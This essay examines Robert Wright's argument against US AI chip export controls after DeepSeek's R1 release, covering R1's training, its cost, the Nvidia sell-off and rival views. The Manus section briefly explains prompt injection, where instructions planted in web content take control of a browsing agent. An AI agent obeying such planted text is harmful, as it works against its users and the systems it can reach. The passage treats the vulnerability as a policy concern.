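# Robert Wright on DeepSeek and the January 2025 shock to US AI policy

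## The chip controls, DeepSeek's R1 and the market fall of January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that came close to the best American ones on tests of mathematics and programming. By then the United States had spent more than two years trying to keep advanced AI chips out of China. A week after the release, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of those chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value. The journalist Robert Wright saw the episode as evidence against the American restrictions, while many of their supporters saw it as a reason to tighten them.

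Wright has written for The New Republic, Time and The Atlantic, and he founded the video-interview site Bloggingheads.tv, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*. His book *Nonzero* (2000) argues that human history has been shaped largely by dealings in which one side can gain without the other losing, and he now publishes a newsletter and podcast called NonZero. He has long criticized US foreign policy, and he calls the export controls and the pressure on American allies to join them a "chip war". The day after Nvidia's fall, Wright (2025) wrote in *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China* that R1 "highlights a fundamental flaw" in that war. Whether R1 does so depends a good deal on which chips the controls stopped, which ones DeepSeek had, and how much it spent.

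### What the controls banned

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Nvidia supplies most of these chips, and people in the field call the processing power they provide "compute". On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines that make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the restrictions on the grounds that China was using such chips in military applications. Six days later, bureau officials described a wider aim at a briefing. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), they said they wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", a phrase borrowed from Jake Sullivan, President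 Biden's national security adviser.

Those are different goals. R1's strong results in maths contests are weak evidence about whether the controls kept chips out of Chinese weapons laboratories, but much better evidence about the size of the lead.

*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a loophole in the first version of the controls. The 2022 rule set limits on a chip's processing power and its interconnect speed (how fast it exchanges data with the chips around it), but a chip that stayed under either limit was legal to sell. Officials foresaw this but assumed that Nvidia would need years to design such a chip, and that Chinese buyers would meanwhile have to use the V100, a model from 2017.

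Nvidia worked around the controls within months. It builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses so that it can switch off a faulty part without scrapping the whole chip. It blew fuses on finished A100s, then its best product, to slow their interconnect without reducing their processing power, and sold the result to China as the A800. The H800, a Chinese-market version of the newer H100, took some minor re-engineering. Both were so close to the originals that, according to reporting CSIS cites, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were on sale. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023. In the intervening year, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China passed $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips.

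The rule of 17 October 2023 covered the A800, the H800 and Intel's rival Gaudi2. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) summed up Washington's message to anyone thinking of designing another high-performance chip for China as "don't even bother". Nvidia still designed one, the H20. Because the new rule dropped the interconnect limit and tightened the one on processing power, the H20 lacks most of the H100's processing power but keeps its fast connections. By early 2025 it was the only member of the H100 family that Chinese AI companies could still buy, according to the consultancy SemiAnalysis in *DeepSeek Debates*.

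The Biden administration issued another rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office and too late to affect R1. It extended licensing to advanced chips sold almost anywhere in the world, with exemptions for close allies and caps for most other countries. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called this a "permission-based structure". He traced it to Washington's alarm in 2023 over a Huawei phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, which he thought specialists had every reason to expect.

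### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Its engineers were used to getting as much speed as possible out of hardware, and High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first chip controls.

R1 is built on V3, an earlier model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 learned in the usual way, by predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a "mixture of experts", saves a great deal of computation. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main training run took less than two months on 2,048 H800s.

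The design puts the experts on different chips, so data has to travel between chips for nearly every token, which is exactly where the H800 is weak. The research group Epoch AI calculated in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* that a single leg of this traffic over the slower network links could have taken more than 11 days of a 55-day run, and training needs several such legs. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the traffic and ran much of the rest at the same time as useful calculation. They also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing it, which required low-level code of a kind most programmers never write. Thompson argues that nobody with H100s would have gone to this trouble, and concludes that DeepSeek probably used legal chips. That seems right for V3. CSIS accepts the inference but points out that it cannot show that DeepSeek used no other chips, and that some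 Chinese media reported that banned H100s were used to train R1. DeepSeek says it trained both models on H800s.

R1 adds reasoning to V3. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and in January 2025 OpenAI's o1 was the usual point of comparison. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a fairly simple way to train such a model. They gave the V3 base model questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer program can check. The model made 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its working in the required place, but none for the quality of the working.

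The training method then compares each attempt with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and the formatting reward is ignored, the average is 0.25, each correct attempt scores about +1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. Training adjusts the model to make attempts like the correct ones more likely. Over about 10,000 rounds, accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the paper's first version). The written working grew longer, and the model began to go back over its steps, although no one had shown it how.

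DeepSeek called this model R1-Zero. It reasoned well but wrote badly, sometimes switching between English and Chinese mid-argument. To make R1, the team went back to the V3 base model, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, and repeated the reward-based training, which is called reinforcement learning. They then trained on about 800,000 worked examples and other samples, and finished with a round that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

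Guo and colleagues report that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1. o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 47.0% to 30.1% on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China. Epoch AI counted 6 wins for o1 in the 11 comparisons. o1 was probably a little better than that suggests, since companies tend to publish the tests on which their own models do well. R1 had caught up with the best reasoning model OpenAI was selling, but OpenAI had already demonstrated a stronger successor, o3.

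DeepSeek (2025) released R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone could download its parameters, run it and build a business on it. The company also sold access to R1 for $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, as VentureBeat reported in *Open source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. Epoch AI attributes most of that gap to OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's very thin one, so the gap is not a good measure of Chinese efficiency.

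DeepSeek also invited others to train models on R1's outputs, a practice called distillation. Some people at OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to media reports mentioned in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Guo and colleagues concede that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI models, but say they did not include them on purpose. Thompson had no proof of deliberate distillation but thought it would be odd if DeepSeek had not done it. If he is right, R1 was cheap partly because American companies had paid to develop models that DeepSeek distilled.

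### What the $5.6 million covers

The most widely repeated figure in January 2025, $5.576 million, was the estimated cost of the final training of DeepSeek's V3 model, not of R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* bases it on 2.788 million hours of H800 time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The main run took 2.664 million of those hours, and the rest went to training the model to handle longer texts and follow instructions.

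DeepSeek stated in the same report that the $5.6 million figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and, because it assumes rented chips, what the company paid for its own. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s, and had invested more than $500 million in chips. Even if this outside estimate were several times too high, $5.6 million would still be a small part of what it cost to build a company that could train V3.

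The figure is credible within its limits. Epoch AI used V3's size and the amount of text it was trained on to calculate that training needed about 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek's cluster could have done that in the reported time at only 23% of its theoretical capacity. Epoch AI remarked that, given those numbers, it was puzzling that the run cost so much.

DeepSeek at first gave no price for the step from V3 to R1, and Epoch AI guessed about $1 million. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper published in the journal Nature later in 2025, reported that the reasoning stage had used 147,000 H800 hours. At the same $2 rate, that came to $294,000: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $82,000 for R1 and $10,000 for preparing examples. Adding the V3 run gives about $5.87 million for the computing in the final training of both models. Training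 the reasoning that so impressed people made up about a twentieth of that total, so any laboratory with a good base model could afford to copy the method.

### From the release to the market fall

R1 came out on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. On 21 January OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to build giant AI data centres in the United States with money from the Japanese investor SoftBank among others. Stargate was a bet that progress in AI requires vast amounts of hardware, while R1 apparently showed how far a company could get with less. Few investors seem to have connected the two that week. Thompson wrote about R1 on the 21st and later admitted that he had completely failed to foresee the reaction. Much of that reaction was to the cost of V3, which had been public for a month.

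By Monday 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app on Apple's US store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, a loss of almost $600 billion and a record for a US-listed company, as Prospect noted in *The AI race shows no country can go it alone* (2025). Investors reasoned that if DeepSeek could build such a model in two months on second-rate chips, the world might need far fewer of Nvidia's best ones.

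There were good reasons to doubt that even then. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, posted the same day that cheaper AI would make people use much more of it, and Thompson added that reasoning models get their results by doing more computation per question. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, soon made a related argument about training costs. Prices partly recovered within the week, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek* (2025), and by March Nvidia had regained most of the loss. The fall therefore reflected surprise more than a considered estimate of how much hardware AI needs.

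Washington was surprised too. Commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shook American confidence in 1957. Trump, one week into his term, called DeepSeek "a wake-up call", the phrase most headlines used. Substack's round-up *DeepSeek, unstacked* records that he also called it "positive".

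## Wright's argument from November 2024 to March 2025

Wright opposed the chip controls well before R1 gave him a new reason to. In late November 2024 he discussed them for nearly two hours with Nathan Labenz, an AI entrepreneur and podcast host, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*. DeepSeek came up only in passing. It had just shown an early reasoning model, about nine weeks after OpenAI announced o1, and Wright asked whether Labenz was suspicious of how the company had managed it. Labenz could not rule out theft but thought it more likely that the Chinese researchers were simply good. Neither man took the model as a sign that the controls were failing. Wright objected at that point to what the controls and the wider AI race would do to relations between the United States and China, an argument that did not depend on DeepSeek catching up.

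### Objections to the race

Wright criticized two essays from 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued in *Situational Awareness* that AGI would lead quickly to superintelligence, so the first country to get there could dominate its rivals within months. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* was mostly about what AI could do for medicine and prosperity, but it also proposed that a coalition of democracies use chip restrictions to build a lead. The coalition would then offer its adversaries a share of the benefits if they would "give up competing with democracies".

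Amodei had not said what that meant, and Wright wanted to know whether China would have to stop competing economically. Wright also doubted that the United States could carry out such a plan, even with the best intentions. After years of holding China back, Washington would have to persuade Beijing of its goodwill, under whichever president was then in office.

Wright also thought the China hawks had failed to account for the harms of racing. AI was going to disrupt the economy and society anyway, and a race would speed up the disruption. Companies would feel pressure to release models without adequate safety tests, and the two countries would become less open with each other about what they were building. He added, more or less as an aside, that China's government might regulate AI more tightly to protect its own stability and gain an advantage by doing so.

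These are predictions, and Wright backed them mainly with his memory of the Cold War. Labenz offered an example from a four-hour war game he had just played at a conference in Berkeley. The game was set during a sudden AI takeoff in 2027, and he represented the safety teams. He demanded a speed limit on development, but the player representing OpenAI refused because China would get ahead. The game later led to a war between the United States and China, and when it began, the players put the odds of an American victory at roughly even. A game like this mostly reflects what its players already believe, but these players' beliefs are of some interest because the conference had drawn people from AI companies and the national security world.

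Wright's most disputable claim was that there was no good evidence that China would impose its form of government on the rest of the world if it won the AI race, as many people who favour racing assume. In his view, Beijing wants trade and friendly votes in international institutions, and will do business with almost any regime. He argued that the United States is the country that tries to remake others, and that Americans project this habit onto China. He raised a possible counterexample, China's pressure on Hollywood studios over maps of the South China Sea, but thought it had other explanations.

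Even if Wright is correct, his point weakens the race framing less than it may seem to, because a government with no wish to export its system could still use overwhelming power to seize territory or dictate terms of trade. Wright acknowledged that Aschenbrenner's scenario does not depend on assuming such a wish.

### What he would do instead

Wright's own alternative, which he called vague, starts with the relationship between the United States and China and turns to AI later. He said that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, but that the United States could surely work something out with Britain because neither country finds the other threatening. His aim is for the United States and China to trust each other enough to let inspectors into their data centres and regularly exchange credible information.

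To get there, he would have Washington give up sanctions over human rights. He called China's treatment of the Uyghurs horrible but said that even targeted sanctions had put innocent Uyghurs out of work. He also suggested a bargain between the two presidents on Taiwan. China would promise not to invade or stage confrontational military displays for the rest of the American president's term. The United States would stop sending Taiwan weapons, and the president would try to prevent visits like Nancy Pelosi's as Speaker of the House. After that, the two governments could discuss how each might assure the other that it was not secretly building an AI capable of giving it global dominance.

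Labenz had already pointed out that nobody can tell from the outside what a data centre is doing. Wright answered that trust has to come first and inspection can follow. He was confident that nobody had tried this and did not think China would refuse, but if it did, he said, "fine. You tried."

It would be worse for Beijing to accept the deal insincerely than to refuse it. China could keep its promise until the president's term ended, and by then Taiwan would have received no new American weapons for several years. Wright's proposal makes sense if the main danger is mutual fear, but much less sense if China is waiting for a good moment to act.

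### Taiwan and the chip factories

Wright's most frequent argument in these months was about Taiwan, where TSMC makes the world's most advanced AI chips. Until the controls, both Chinese and American companies could buy them. A war over the island would almost certainly shut down the factories. American forces might bomb them if they were losing, or the Dutch company that supplies the most advanced machinery could stop servicing it. Both countries would then lose their best chips, which gave both a reason to avoid war. Wright likened this to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which a nuclear attack by either side would have destroyed both.

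The controls then cut China off from TSMC's best chips, so it had less to lose if the factories were destroyed. Wright imagined an invasion driven by calculation rather than spite. Chinese officials would weigh it again each year, aware that American arms shipments were making it harder the longer they waited, and caring less than before about what happened to TSMC. The controls had also spurred China to build up its own chip industry. After a war, it might even be better supplied than the West with the next grade of chip down, the kind used in smartphones.

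Chinese leaders might also want to disable the factories as a goal in itself if they thought that AGI would give the United States lasting dominance and that American companies were close to it. Destroying TSMC would have set both countries back when both were buying from it, but because of the controls, most of the damage would now fall on the American side.

"You can't argue with the game theory here," Wright told Labenz. He is right about the direction of the effect. If a country has less to lose from a war, and nothing else changes, it has less reason to avoid one. But several objections raised in the conversation suggest that the effect may not be large.

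Labenz passed on a question from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter. Mowshowitz asked why TSMC was still there if the Chinese government believed what many American AI leaders believe about how soon AGI will arrive. Wright answered that an invasion would bring many sanctions on an already troubled economy, and that China had plenty of geopolitical reasons to hesitate. This is a good reply to Mowshowitz but does little to support Wright's own argument, because if sanctions and isolation are what restrain Beijing, losing access to some AI chips changes its incentives only a little.

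Mowshowitz's explanation was that Chinese leaders did not, in their gut, believe in a sudden AI takeoff. Wright suspected that they were only starting to take the idea seriously. If so, their motive to attack Taiwan to prevent AGI would mostly arise later. Neither man mentioned that wrecking TSMC would stop the supply of new chips but leave American companies with those they already had. An attack would therefore do less to prevent AGI if AGI were already close.

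Labenz pointed out that modern cars are full of ordinary chips and that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's supply. Wright replied that many of these are low-performance chips. That is true, but China needs them too, and the controls are aimed at the advanced ones. According to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis of whether Taiwan's chips protect it from war, China still imports more than $400 billion worth of semiconductors from all sources and reportedly meets only about 16% of its own needs. Nor was China completely cut off from AI chips. It could still buy Nvidia's H20, which TSMC also makes, until Washington banned it in April 2025.

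Defense Priorities, a think tank that shares much of Wright's scepticism about American foreign policy, agrees with him that China could not take over Taiwan's chip factories and keep them running, since they depend on supplies from the United States and its allies. But it considers Taiwan's "silicon shield" a weak deterrent anyway, because Beijing may accept enormous economic losses if it thinks unification is becoming unattainable. If that is correct, the export controls weakened a deterrent that never did much to prevent a war.

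Wright complained in part that he saw no sign the Biden administration had thought any of this through. This complaint is valid despite the objections, because even a small increase in the chance of a war between nuclear powers is serious, and the people who designed the controls should have weighed it. He was less justified in treating the argument as too clear-cut to dispute.

### What he made of R1

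In *The AI Wave Accelerates*, published four days after R1's release, Wright (2025) presented the model chiefly as a sign that AI was moving faster than people had assumed. He expected R1 to speed up other researchers' work more than OpenAI's closed models did, because anyone could download it. He noted that people had recently been predicting a slowdown, since adding computing power and data to training was bringing smaller gains, but that reasoning models had pushed that worry aside. Alongside R1, he cited a forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, of a 50% chance of AGI within three years. He did not mention export controls in the passage on R1.

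By 28 January Wright had made the connection, but he did not explain the chip war's "fundamental flaw" in the free part of that day's post. He offered the public a short video on the Taiwan argument and kept a 13-minute conversation about DeepSeek with his managing editor, Connor Echols, for paying subscribers. The phrase could mean that the controls had failed to slow China, that scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient, or that the controls were speeding up China's own chip industry. Each claim would need different evidence, so it would be a mistake to attribute any one of them to him.

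On 5 February he recorded *The Truth About DeepSeek* (2025), an hour-long conversation with Paul Triolo in which they discussed, among other topics, whether the chip war had really backfired. Triolo follows Chinese technology for Albright Stonebridge Group, a firm that advises companies on doing business abroad. Wright had told Labenz that Triolo was the only person he had found who had written about the Taiwan problem.

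Triolo and Alvin Graylin, a technology entrepreneur, published *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* in MIT Technology Review on 21 January 2025, the day after R1 came out. They wrote that large amounts of advanced compute no longer gave the United States a lasting advantage and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "essentially disappeared". This was an overstatement, because OpenAI had already demonstrated o3. According to the digest *Analysts debate export-control strategy* (2025), Triolo questioned in his newsletter that month whether finely targeted controls were feasible, let alone worthwhile. He also argued that the spread of advanced AI to malicious users gave the two countries more reason to cooperate on safety.

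He made the case at length in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in mid-2025. He writes that researchers first proposed restricting compute to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, and that around 2021 and 2022 the idea narrowed into a policy aimed at China. He puts the cost to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, without giving a breakdown, and counts China's retaliatory curbs on rare earths and other critical minerals as further harm. Like Wright, he warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were using TSMC's chips to get close to AGI.

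His best point is about timing. He says some supporters of the controls now concede that the policy could take a decade to give American developers a clear advantage. If AGI is only a few years off, as many of the same people believe, the advantage will come too late. If it is further away, China will have had a decade to improve its own chips. The argument depends on that ten-year estimate, so someone who expects the controls to work sooner can reject it.

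### Manus and the "fool's errand"

Wright's clearest freely available statement about what R1 showed came in a March article that was mostly about something else. A Chinese company had released Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks by itself instead of just answering questions. It could research stocks online and turn the results into interactive charts, or look someone up and build a website about them. Some commentators called this another DeepSeek moment. Others pointed out that Manus combined abilities that American products already had, and that it relied heavily on Anthropic's model Claude.

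Wright and Echols (2025), in *The real message from China’s latest AI sensation*, thought both camps had missed what was important. An agent that browses the web is vulnerable to "prompt injection", in which someone takes control of it by planting instructions where it will read them. Manus apparently had no defence against this. The economist Tyler Cowen had observed that there was no clear way to keep a foreign agent out of American computer systems, and Wright and Echols added that online havoc can cross borders even if no American uses the agent. They classed AI agents with pandemics and climate change as dangers that no country can control alone, and concluded that governments would need common rules and perhaps a treaty.

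The general point is more convincing than the example of Manus, which runs on Claude, so an American company could cut it off. The argument is much stronger for an agent built on an open-weight model such as R1, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded it.

The article then discussed Anthropic, which had just told the US government that its newest model was getting better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, and had recommended tighter export controls. Wright and Echols replied that the DeepSeek moment in January suggested tightening the controls might be "a fool's errand", because "fairly draconian" restrictions had already failed to keep China away from the frontier of AI. They also said the controls made cooperation less likely and war over Taiwan more likely.

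R1 shows that the controls in force up to then had not kept China far behind, but it is weaker evidence about what stricter controls could do. The H800s that DeepSeek says it used were legal for the first year of the controls, so the restrictions on the chips that mattered most had not been especially strict.

This argument is also in some tension with the one about Taiwan. The controls can weaken deterrence only if they deprive China of chips it values, but they are futile only if China does well without those chips. Both can be true, since China may feel the loss badly and still build good models by working around the shortage. In that case, the United States has taken on the added risk for little benefit. But the better China copes without TSMC's best chips, the less its access to them can have restrained it over Taiwan.

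### Mutually assured AI malfunction

Earlier that month Wright had tested his views against a proposal from people who supported the controls. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on 5 March with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI. They start from the idea that a country close to superintelligence would terrify its rivals, who might expect it to dominate them for good. Those rivals could sabotage the project covertly, mount a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. If every government knows this, none should make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist and suggesting ways to keep it stable, not urging anyone to attack.

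*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM is an alternative to racing, since the expected result is that both sides slow down. Wright agreed with Hendrycks that a country might lash out if it saw its rival pulling away, but he did not agree that fear of this would keep the peace. In *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, the post introducing his podcast with Hendrycks, Wright objected that the rules are fuzzier than those of nuclear deterrence and that each side's actions are easier to misread. A nuclear strike is much easier to recognise than a data centre, or a jump in a model's abilities, that amounts to a bid for dominance.

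His example was the chip controls, which all three men support. Wright suspected that China found them more threatening than American officials realised. If so, the United States could unknowingly provoke the sabotage that MAIM is supposed to deter. To avoid this, a government would need to be consistently good at what Wright calls cognitive empathy, which means understanding how a situation looks to someone else without having to sympathise. He considers the United States historically very bad at it.

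A defender of MAIM could reply that a government unsure exactly where the line is may stay well back from it, but this works only if the government knows it is near a line, and in Wright's example it does not. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if companies learn to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile attack remains, and a government that sees its rival pulling ahead must then either accept the rival's lead or risk a war.

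After the exchange, Wright was more convinced that the race was dangerous. He called for the United States and China to open serious talks on AI and agree on some "rules of the road", but did not specify the rules in his post. Triolo's more detailed essay in The Cairo Review proposes a standing channel between the two governments on AGI and full Chinese participation in the international safety talks that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023. He also proposes that Chinese companies join the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and that Washington consider building confidence by easing controls on chips for running AI models. Triolo is encouraged by past agreements with China on nuclear testing and proliferation. However, seismometers can detect a nuclear test from other continents, and there is no comparable way to detect a training run.

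## How supporters of the chip controls read R1, and the replies

Dario Amodei, whose plan for a coalition of democracies Wright had questioned in November, gave the fullest defence of the controls. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published about a week after R1 came out, he wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". His company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, so he was not a neutral judge. But his claim about what V3 should have cost is fairly easy to check and mostly right, though his claim about what the controls could achieve is less well supported.

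### The falling cost of training

Amodei first observes that spending more on training reliably gives a better model. In his made-up example, $1 million buys a model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, $10 million buys 40% and $100 million buys 60%. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less. If a discovery doubles efficiency, the 40% model costs $5 million. Companies mostly respond by spending as much or more on a smarter model, so they do not need fewer chips.

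Amodei guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. His only measured figure is much lower, a gain of about 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms, which his team estimated in 2020. That figure left out better hardware, and he thinks progress has sped up since. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim wrote for The Wire China, gives some independent support. They say that better algorithms halve the computing a task needs roughly every eight months, and that better hardware doubles performance for the same money every two years. Combined, those rates give a fourfold gain a year.

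Amodei judged V3 to be "on-trend at best". He disclosed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Suppose, for illustration, that it cost $30 million and that DeepSeek trained V3 ten months later. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall over ten months by a factor of 4^(10/12), or about 3.2, so an equally good model should cost about $9.4 million. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million, 40% less. But Amodei also thought V3 was worse than Sonnet, by about as much as halving the training budget would make it. That lowers the expected cost to $4.7 million, slightly less than DeepSeek's figure.

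The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Amodei puts V3 seven to ten months behind comparable American models, and using seven months instead of ten raises the expected cost from $9.4 million to $13.4 million. Part of the fourfold trend also comes from newer hardware, but DeepSeek's H800s belonged to the same generation as the H100s American companies used. With RAND's rate for algorithms alone, the expected cost after ten months is $12.6 million, more than twice what DeepSeek reported. V3 then looks ordinary only after the adjustment for quality, which is Amodei's own estimate of a rival's product. Amodei also does not say exactly what his figure for Sonnet includes, while DeepSeek's excludes earlier experiments and salaries.

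Even so, all of these versions are far from the popular story that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Some of Amodei's critics agreed with him here. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus conceded in *AI Geopolitics debate!* that American companies would have reached the same costs before long, though he thought it embarrassing that a leaner company abroad got there first. A Chinese engineer called DeepSeek's success the predictable next step for any team with enough money and skill, in a rebuttal of Amodei that circulated widely on WeChat and appears in English in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. Amodei thought the main news was that a Chinese company had taken that step first.

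Dario Amodei found R1 less interesting than V3. Companies had just begun spending on reinforcement learning for reasoning, so raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains, and for a while anyone with a strong base model could make them. He guessed that R1 had been very cheap to make once V3 existed. Scientific American later reported that DeepSeek had disclosed a cost of $294,000, which is consistent with his guess.

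### Millions of chips

Amodei's case for the controls concerns much more powerful AI. He expected systems "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought that making them would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He expected several American companies to have that many chips. If China had them too, he argued, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If China did not, the United States and its allies would lead alone for a time, and might make that lead last because AI would help them build better AI.

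By this standard, DeepSeek had few chips. Amodei used SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, and guessed that the big American AI companies had only two or three times as many. A talented team with that much hardware could be expected to build a good model. A million chips would be 20 times as many, and he argued that smugglers who can hide $1 billion of trade would struggle to hide $10 billion.

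This is a good reason not to conclude from R1 that the controls can never work. But Amodei goes too far when he says he does not believe the controls were ever meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. The 2022 rule made no allowance for that many chips, and the officials behind it wanted the largest lead possible. A Chinese model came close to o1 within months, which was a setback for that goal whether or not China gets a million more chips.

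Marcus doubted that anyone would need millions of chips. He pointed out that human brains run on about 20 watts, and said that with the right software hundreds or even dozens of chips might be enough. He also called Amodei's dates made up, and offered him a $100,000 bet that AI would not be smarter than almost all humans by the end of 2027. The brain shows that far more efficient intelligence is physically possible, but we can't infer much from it about how soon engineers will get there. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, cites the same 20-watt figure to argue that efficiency will keep improving, but still expects companies to want all the chips they can get.

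Allen's own reporting is a bigger problem for Amodei's argument. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, for shell companies acting for the Chinese firm Huawei. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, and about three-quarters of these chips survive assembly, so the dies would yield roughly 750,000 chips. Each reportedly performs about 60% as well as an H100 at running models, so together they would be equivalent to very roughly 450,000 H100s for that purpose. They are much worse for training, and even Huawei's employees complained about the software. But Allen expected China to have millions of Ascends within a year or two, so the amount of useful computing the chips do is a better way to tell Amodei's two worlds apart than the number of chips.

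Chip controls might also fail to keep the most powerful models in American hands. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that China could steal the first such models almost immediately. The same page offers a charitable reading, in which China would still lack the chips to run enough copies. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that protecting models from theft by states for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible with the American government's help.

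### Late and leaky controls

Other defenders focused on how badly Washington had carried out the policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) argued that the controls took full effect only in October 2023, when the H800 loophole closed, and that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver. Until the next generation arrived, Chinese companies could rely on their stockpiles and make up for older chips with clever engineering or more electricity. The gap would widen as American companies moved to newer chips and the Chinese stock aged.

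The chips DeepSeek used for training fit this account. Nvidia confirmed that DeepSeek had received the H800s used for R1 before the rules tightened, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, and DeepSeek acknowledged using older A100s for preparatory work on a smaller model. This mostly answers which chips R1 was trained on, but not which other chips DeepSeek had. According to CSIS, SemiAnalysis thought the company also had access to at least 10,000 banned H100s.

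Saying that the controls have not had time to work is a convenient defence of a policy that has just disappointed people, and it would be worthless if supporters could repeat it indefinitely. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a period specific enough to test. It allows two to three years from October 2023, which ends in late 2025 or late 2026, about when Amodei expected the decisive systems. That timing also partly answers Paul Triolo's objection that the advantage might take a decade to arrive. Amodei thought China's own chips might catch up in 10 to 15 years, and told ChinaTalk that in AI this was "almost irrelevant". The Chinese engineer accepted that the controls would delay some breakthroughs but thought that supply chains and Chinese hardware would eventually overcome them. His view differs from Amodei's less than it seems to, because Amodei's case depends only on a delay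 that falls in the right years.

Several defenders wanted Washington to ban the H20 next. RAND calculated that the H100 has 6.7 times the computing performance of the H20, which makes the H20 poor for training. But the H20 can move data in and out of memory very quickly, which a chip needs to do to run a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. In December 2024 the United States had restricted sales to China of the fast memory that makes this possible, yet Nvidia could still sell China a finished chip with the memory inside. Lin and Heim added that news of the memory restrictions had leaked in July, which gave Chinese buyers months to stock up. Allen criticized the delay for removing the element of surprise.

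The Foundation for American Innovation also wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting banned chips through foreign cloud services, which the rules then allowed. Almost all supporters of the controls wanted a stronger Bureau of Industry and Security. According to CSIS, the bureau had fewer than 600 employees and a budget under $200 million to police all American exports with both civilian and military uses.

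Smuggling is the hardest of these gaps to measure. CSIS cites reporters at The Information who found eight smuggling networks, each with more than $100 million in sales to China. The total is at least $800 million, close to the $1 billion that Amodei thought smugglers could hide, and nobody knows how many networks the reporters missed. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed to Singapore's 22% share of Nvidia's projected revenue, but this evidence is weaker than it looked because a billing address does not show where a chip went. CSIS notes that Singapore was the billing address for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest fiscal year and the shipping address for only 2%.

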